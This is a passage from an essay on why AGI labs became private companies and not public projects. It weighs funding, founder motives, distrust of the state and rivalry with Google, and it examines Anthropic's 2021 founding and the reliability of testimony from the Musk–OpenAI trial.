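Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, shares Hassabis's unease about leaving AGI to companies. In an interview shown on 13 September 2026, Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked him how much personal responsibility he felt for where AI was going. WCBM's column *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (2026) quotes him as replying that it had "always been very strange" for a private company to build this technology. He said people often asked him why government wasn't doing it, and "the strangest thing about it is I agree with them".

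Kent asked Amodei whether he would give the technology up to the government. "To the right combination of governments," he said. He became more careful when she asked whether he would really hand over Anthropic. He feared that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company, and suggested that a group of elected governments might have "some kind of joint governance". Rupar (2026), who posted part of the interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had supported regulation because the government and the public needed "a stake". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that he also called for AI development to slow down.

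In context, Amodei was mainly asking for shared oversight of private labs. He had already raised this concern in November 2025, when he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions. But seven weeks after the September interview, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus to sell shares on the stock market, which would leave it a private lab with many more owners. He also called the arrangement strange without explaining how it came about, although he had commented on Altman's essays in 2015 and worked at OpenAI from 2016.

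### Seven explanations

Musk and his lawyer, Steven Molo, blame governments for failing to act on his warnings. Their argument doesn't depend on a formal refusal, because a president who hears a warning and does nothing has in effect refused. Someone who thinks the danger is urgent can't wait years for the government to act.

Another possible explanation is that nobody brought a government a proposal to build AGI that it could have accepted. None of the participants has argued this outright, though OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, came close when he questioned whether Musk had raised AI safety with Obama. The best support for it is that ministers paid for AI when someone brought them a concrete proposal, as Canada's universities did.

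It is hard to tell whether governments were unwilling to create a public laboratory or were never asked, because people who expect a refusal often don't ask. Altman thought the US government had lost the technology industry's trust, which may be why he never proposed one. A message in which one of the founders considered asking and decided it was hopeless would help a great deal to settle the question, but none has surfaced.

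Altman explains the for-profit company by the need for money. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026) reports that Savitt told the jury OpenAI needed the company to buy computing power and pay top scientists, and so keep up with DeepMind. The strongest version of this argument is that the founders' characters hardly matter, because anyone who tries to build AGI will eventually need billions of dollars and have to offer staff shares, and only investors will agree to both.

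*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) supports part of this. In this study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Lévesque compared Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which adopted unusual structures to protect their missions. She found that all three started from the idea that AI is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives, yet "ultimately move to the beat of the market" because they have to keep raising money. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

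If Lévesque is right, the choice between a charity and a company mattered less than OpenAI's founders thought. But all three of her cases are private, so they can't show how a public laboratory would have behaved. It would have depended on legislators for its budget and might have changed its mission to please them.

Other explanations concern what the founders wanted for themselves. Savitt said Musk was after "the keys to the kingdom". Musk said Altman and Brockman wanted to "get rich", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026). The journalist Karen Hao makes a broader argument in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), for which she interviewed about 260 people, though not Altman. She compared AI companies to colonial empires when Hendrix asked her about the book in *Decolonizing the Future* (2025). She said each empire claimed to be morally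 better than its rivals and used that claim to justify growing strong enough to beat them.

In 2015, OpenAI's founders took for granted that they would handle AGI better than Google. People who think this way have little reason to hand the work to a state unless they think the state would handle it even better.

Hao told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that rivalry and ego influenced the founders' decisions, but that the basic fault is structural. She does not believe nicer founders would have solved the problem, because whoever runs such a company makes decisions for billions of people who have no formal way to hold them to account. She also recalled asking Brockman and Sutskever in 2019 why anyone should spend billions of dollars on AGI. She said Brockman paused for around 12 seconds, which she took as a bad sign. The pause is weak evidence about motives,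 since the founders had been giving one another reasons in emails for years.

Research on the AI safety field suggests a less personal explanation. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes overlapping communities with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members recruit through online forums and career advice, fund research and prizes, and take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. People in such a network can find money, researchers and an employer among people they already trust. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave a grant to OpenAI, where two of its advisers worked. Founders in this position could overlook the option of a public laboratory without being hostile to the state.

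Scientific opinion may also help explain the outcome. Public funders usually need expert support, while investors can ignore the experts, and in 2017 the Pentagon's advisers in JASON thought AGI received too much attention. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Hanna and Bender go further and call AGI a "vague signifier" that helps technology companies raise money and avoid accountability. They point out that OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement with Microsoft defined it by $100 billion in profit. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres also argued, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. A careful official might well refuse to fund AGI if nobody can define it or test it.

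Hanna and Bender doubted in 2025 that AGI was imminent. That doubt looks less convincing after another year and a half of progress, but their point that the term is vague does not depend on it. However, they report that promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate, a huge data centre project that Donald Trump announced, and a House vote to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The term was just as vague by then, so vagueness alone does not keep governments away. AGI was also more than a slogan for investors. Brockman and Sutskever risked losing their main donor in September 2017 because they feared an "AGI dictatorship".

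Musk also blames Google. Quartz reported that he told the court a dispute with Larry Page had spurred him to start OpenAI. The strongest case for this explanation is that Google already had the researchers and the computers, so only an organisation that could hire within weeks had any hope of catching up. Hao similarly described OpenAI as "an anti-DeepMind, an anti-Google". She thinks DeepMind had not treated AGI as a race, or as something that required enormous scale, until OpenAI did. She is probably right about the race, since Altman's plan in June 2015 was to be first. But she makes the turn to scale sound too early, because Sutskever still ranked ideas above large clusters in February 2016.

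Several of these explanations could be true together. They differ in what a historian should expect to find:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments were unwilling | Officials understood a request and declined it before the founders planned OpenAI | The founders went ahead without waiting for an answer |
| Nobody seriously asked them to build | No proposal had a budget and a host, while governments funded other AI plans that did | Detailed requests for a large public AI laboratory also failed |
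| Only investors could pay | Labs became companies as hardware costs rose, whoever led them | Founders went private while costs were low, or refused large sums |
| Founders wanted control | They turned down money that came with someone else's authority | They gave outsiders real power over the lab |
| Founders distrusted the state | They considered a public laboratory and rejected it | They asked governments for money |
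| AGI lacked scientific standing | Governments took an interest once AI improved, without a better request | Governments paid for equally speculative science |
| Google was ahead | The founders chose their plans mainly to compete with DeepMind | AGI labs were private even when they had no rival |

### Would a state project have been worse?

Some people defend the private outcome because they think governments would have done more harm. Dmitri Bolt, who wrote the column about Amodei's interview, thinks everyone should be "abundantly thankful" that no government bureau is building AI. More careful critics worry about arms races, secrecy and concentrated power.

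Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke other powers. A rival that expected to lose might sabotage the project, much as the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Companies also race one another, but one that falls behind usually loses only money. The best reply is that a government could merge the laboratories on its territory and end the race among them. Whether that benefit outweighs the risk of provoking other powers depends on how close the foreign competition is. In 2015 no other country had a laboratory near DeepMind's level, so an international project could have started with much less suspicion than one would face today. A purely American project, however, might have led another country to start a rival one.

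States can also hide dangerous work and the accidents it causes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. But such secrecy comes more from military control than from public ownership, and CERN, which is publicly funded, publishes its results. Private labs keep secrets as well. Hao told Cadwalladr that OpenAI's staff tightly controlled what she could see and whom she could meet in 2019. Some secrecy is useful if it stops thieves from taking a dangerous model.

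The worry about concentrated power is the hardest to answer. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would concentrate far more power than several competing ones. A government already has an army, a police force and the right to tax, and with a superintelligence it might no longer need anyone's cooperation. But voters can remove a democratic government and courts can overrule it, while the public cannot vote out a company's board.

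Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, tried to restrain a private lab from inside. In an article that TIME quoted, they concluded that self-regulation would be "unenforceable" under the pressure of profit. They wanted governments to play an active role, and that position supports outside oversight but not necessarily a state laboratory.

Amodei thinks the concentration of power comes mostly from the technology. In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he attributed it to scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers use more resources. Whoever can spend the most then tends to lead, under any form of ownership, and institutions such as courts have to spread the power out again. If he is right, the checks on the owner matter more than whether the owner is a company or a state.

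Hao doubts that private ownership will keep AI out of the state's hands for long. She compares today's AI companies to the East India Company, which gained economic and then political power in India and ruled for about a century before the British government took over its territories. Brockman expected something similar to happen faster when he put a "government project" last on his list in 2017.

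Most of this case against a state project dates from after 2020, so people could have made it to justify an outcome that had already happened. It helps explain the outcome only if the founders had it in mind at the time. Altman did object in 2015 to one government owning AGI. Amodei warned colleagues about an arms race in 2017, but he was objecting to a plan to sell AGI to rival states. Neither man is on record as considering a public laboratory.

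### Anthropic's choice in 2021

Anthropic is a useful test because its founders had to choose again between a private lab and a public institution. Seven people left OpenAI and started Anthropic in early 2021. They included Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who had once worked as a congressional staffer, and Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work. They knew the arguments about risk and how governments worked, and they also chose to start a company.

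In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), an interview a year later, they explained that they wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed on it. They would train very large models and do safety research on them. They thought they needed large models because some abilities and faults appear only at a certain size. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. But Dario Amodei said that a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two- or three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion was right 70 or 80% of the time. He compared this to the fear that AI might change suddenly as it approaches human ability.

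Safety research became expensive for people who believed that the important problems appear only in the largest models, because they needed the same hardware as the companies they worried about. Stuart Russell's centre, by contrast, could study safety in 2016 on about $1.1 million a year.

Amodei has since given a blunter reason for leaving OpenAI. About four years after Anthropic's founding, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had not felt OpenAI's leaders were taking the dangers seriously. In a February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said it was better to "go off and do your own thing" than to argue with someone else's vision. Both accounts are compatible with his milder one from 2022, but by then OpenAI was Anthropic's main competitor and he had more reason to criticise it.

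In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic's founders had considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and an ordinary corporation. They chose a public benefit corporation because it could issue shares to investors and gave the founders some protection from shareholder lawsuits if, for example, they held back a model that might not be safe. She did not mention a public body among the options. In August 2021, within months of the company's founding, Clark, one of the founders, and the researcher Jess Whittlestone published a proposal for governments to monitor AI development, but no founder is known to have asked a government to build advanced AI itself.

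In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) add the founders' view that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. The three had advised Anthropic as lawyers on a further safeguard, a trust whose members have no financial stake. The trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three, a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors, and no government has a seat. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the rules without the trustees' consent. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation gave its purpose as developing AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which leaves the company to decide what counts as an improvement.

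In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million, nearly as much as OpenAI's nonprofit received in donations between 2016 and 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. So rich people who were worried about AI invested much more readily than they had donated, as the money explanation predicts.

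The wish for control explains this case less well. The founders clearly wanted to run their own organisation, but they also planned to give outsiders a majority on the board, subject to the shareholders' override. Scientific standing does not explain much here either. Several of the founders had helped to build OpenAI's GPT-3, which had made large models far more credible by 2020, yet the founders still did not turn to a government. Google's lead is also a weak explanation, since they were mainly breaking away from OpenAI.

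The founders' choice is not an independent test, though, because they had worked at OpenAI, knew the same investors and had watched its capped-profit company raise a billion dollars from Microsoft. The same choice by people with no ties to OpenAI would be stronger evidence.

### How far to trust the testimony

Much of the founders' own explanation comes from a trial over whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, so the lawyers had little reason to ask why OpenAI was not a public laboratory. Musk's side had some reason to, because Molo wanted the jury to believe that governments had failed to act, and a letter in which an official turned Musk away would have helped him. No such letter is known to exist. Its absence is more informative than the lack of documents about a public laboratory, because nobody in the courtroom was looking for those.

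Both sides also had an interest in how they remembered events. According to PBS, Musk said he was at first excited about his co-founders, then lost confidence in them, and in late 2022 began to suspect they were betraying their promise. The late date suited his case because his claims had a three-year time limit. He also owned a competing AI business.

Altman and Brockman needed people to believe that the for-profit company was unavoidable. Newsday (2026) reported that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and that Musk wanted Altman removed. PBS added that losing the case could have derailed OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. Hindsight also makes it easy to say in 2026 that only investors could have paid, since they did pay, but in December 2015 the same people thought a charity was the right structure.

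The emails are less influenced by hindsight, but they are missing passages that may matter. The text that OpenAI blacked out below Brockman's July 2017 list could change how historians understand the founders' attitude to the state.

The largest gap in the evidence is on the government side. No official has publicly confirmed Musk's account of his meeting with Obama, and the intelligence officials who described Altman's requests did so anonymously. White House records may fill some of this gap. Anyone has been able to request records from Obama's presidency since January 2022 and from Trump's first term since January 2026, although officials can withhold some of them for longer. The Obama records may include notes from the Musk meeting, if an aide took any. Ed Felten, who ran the White House workshops on AI, and Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA when Altman was reportedly asking intelligence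 officials for billions, would also be worth asking.
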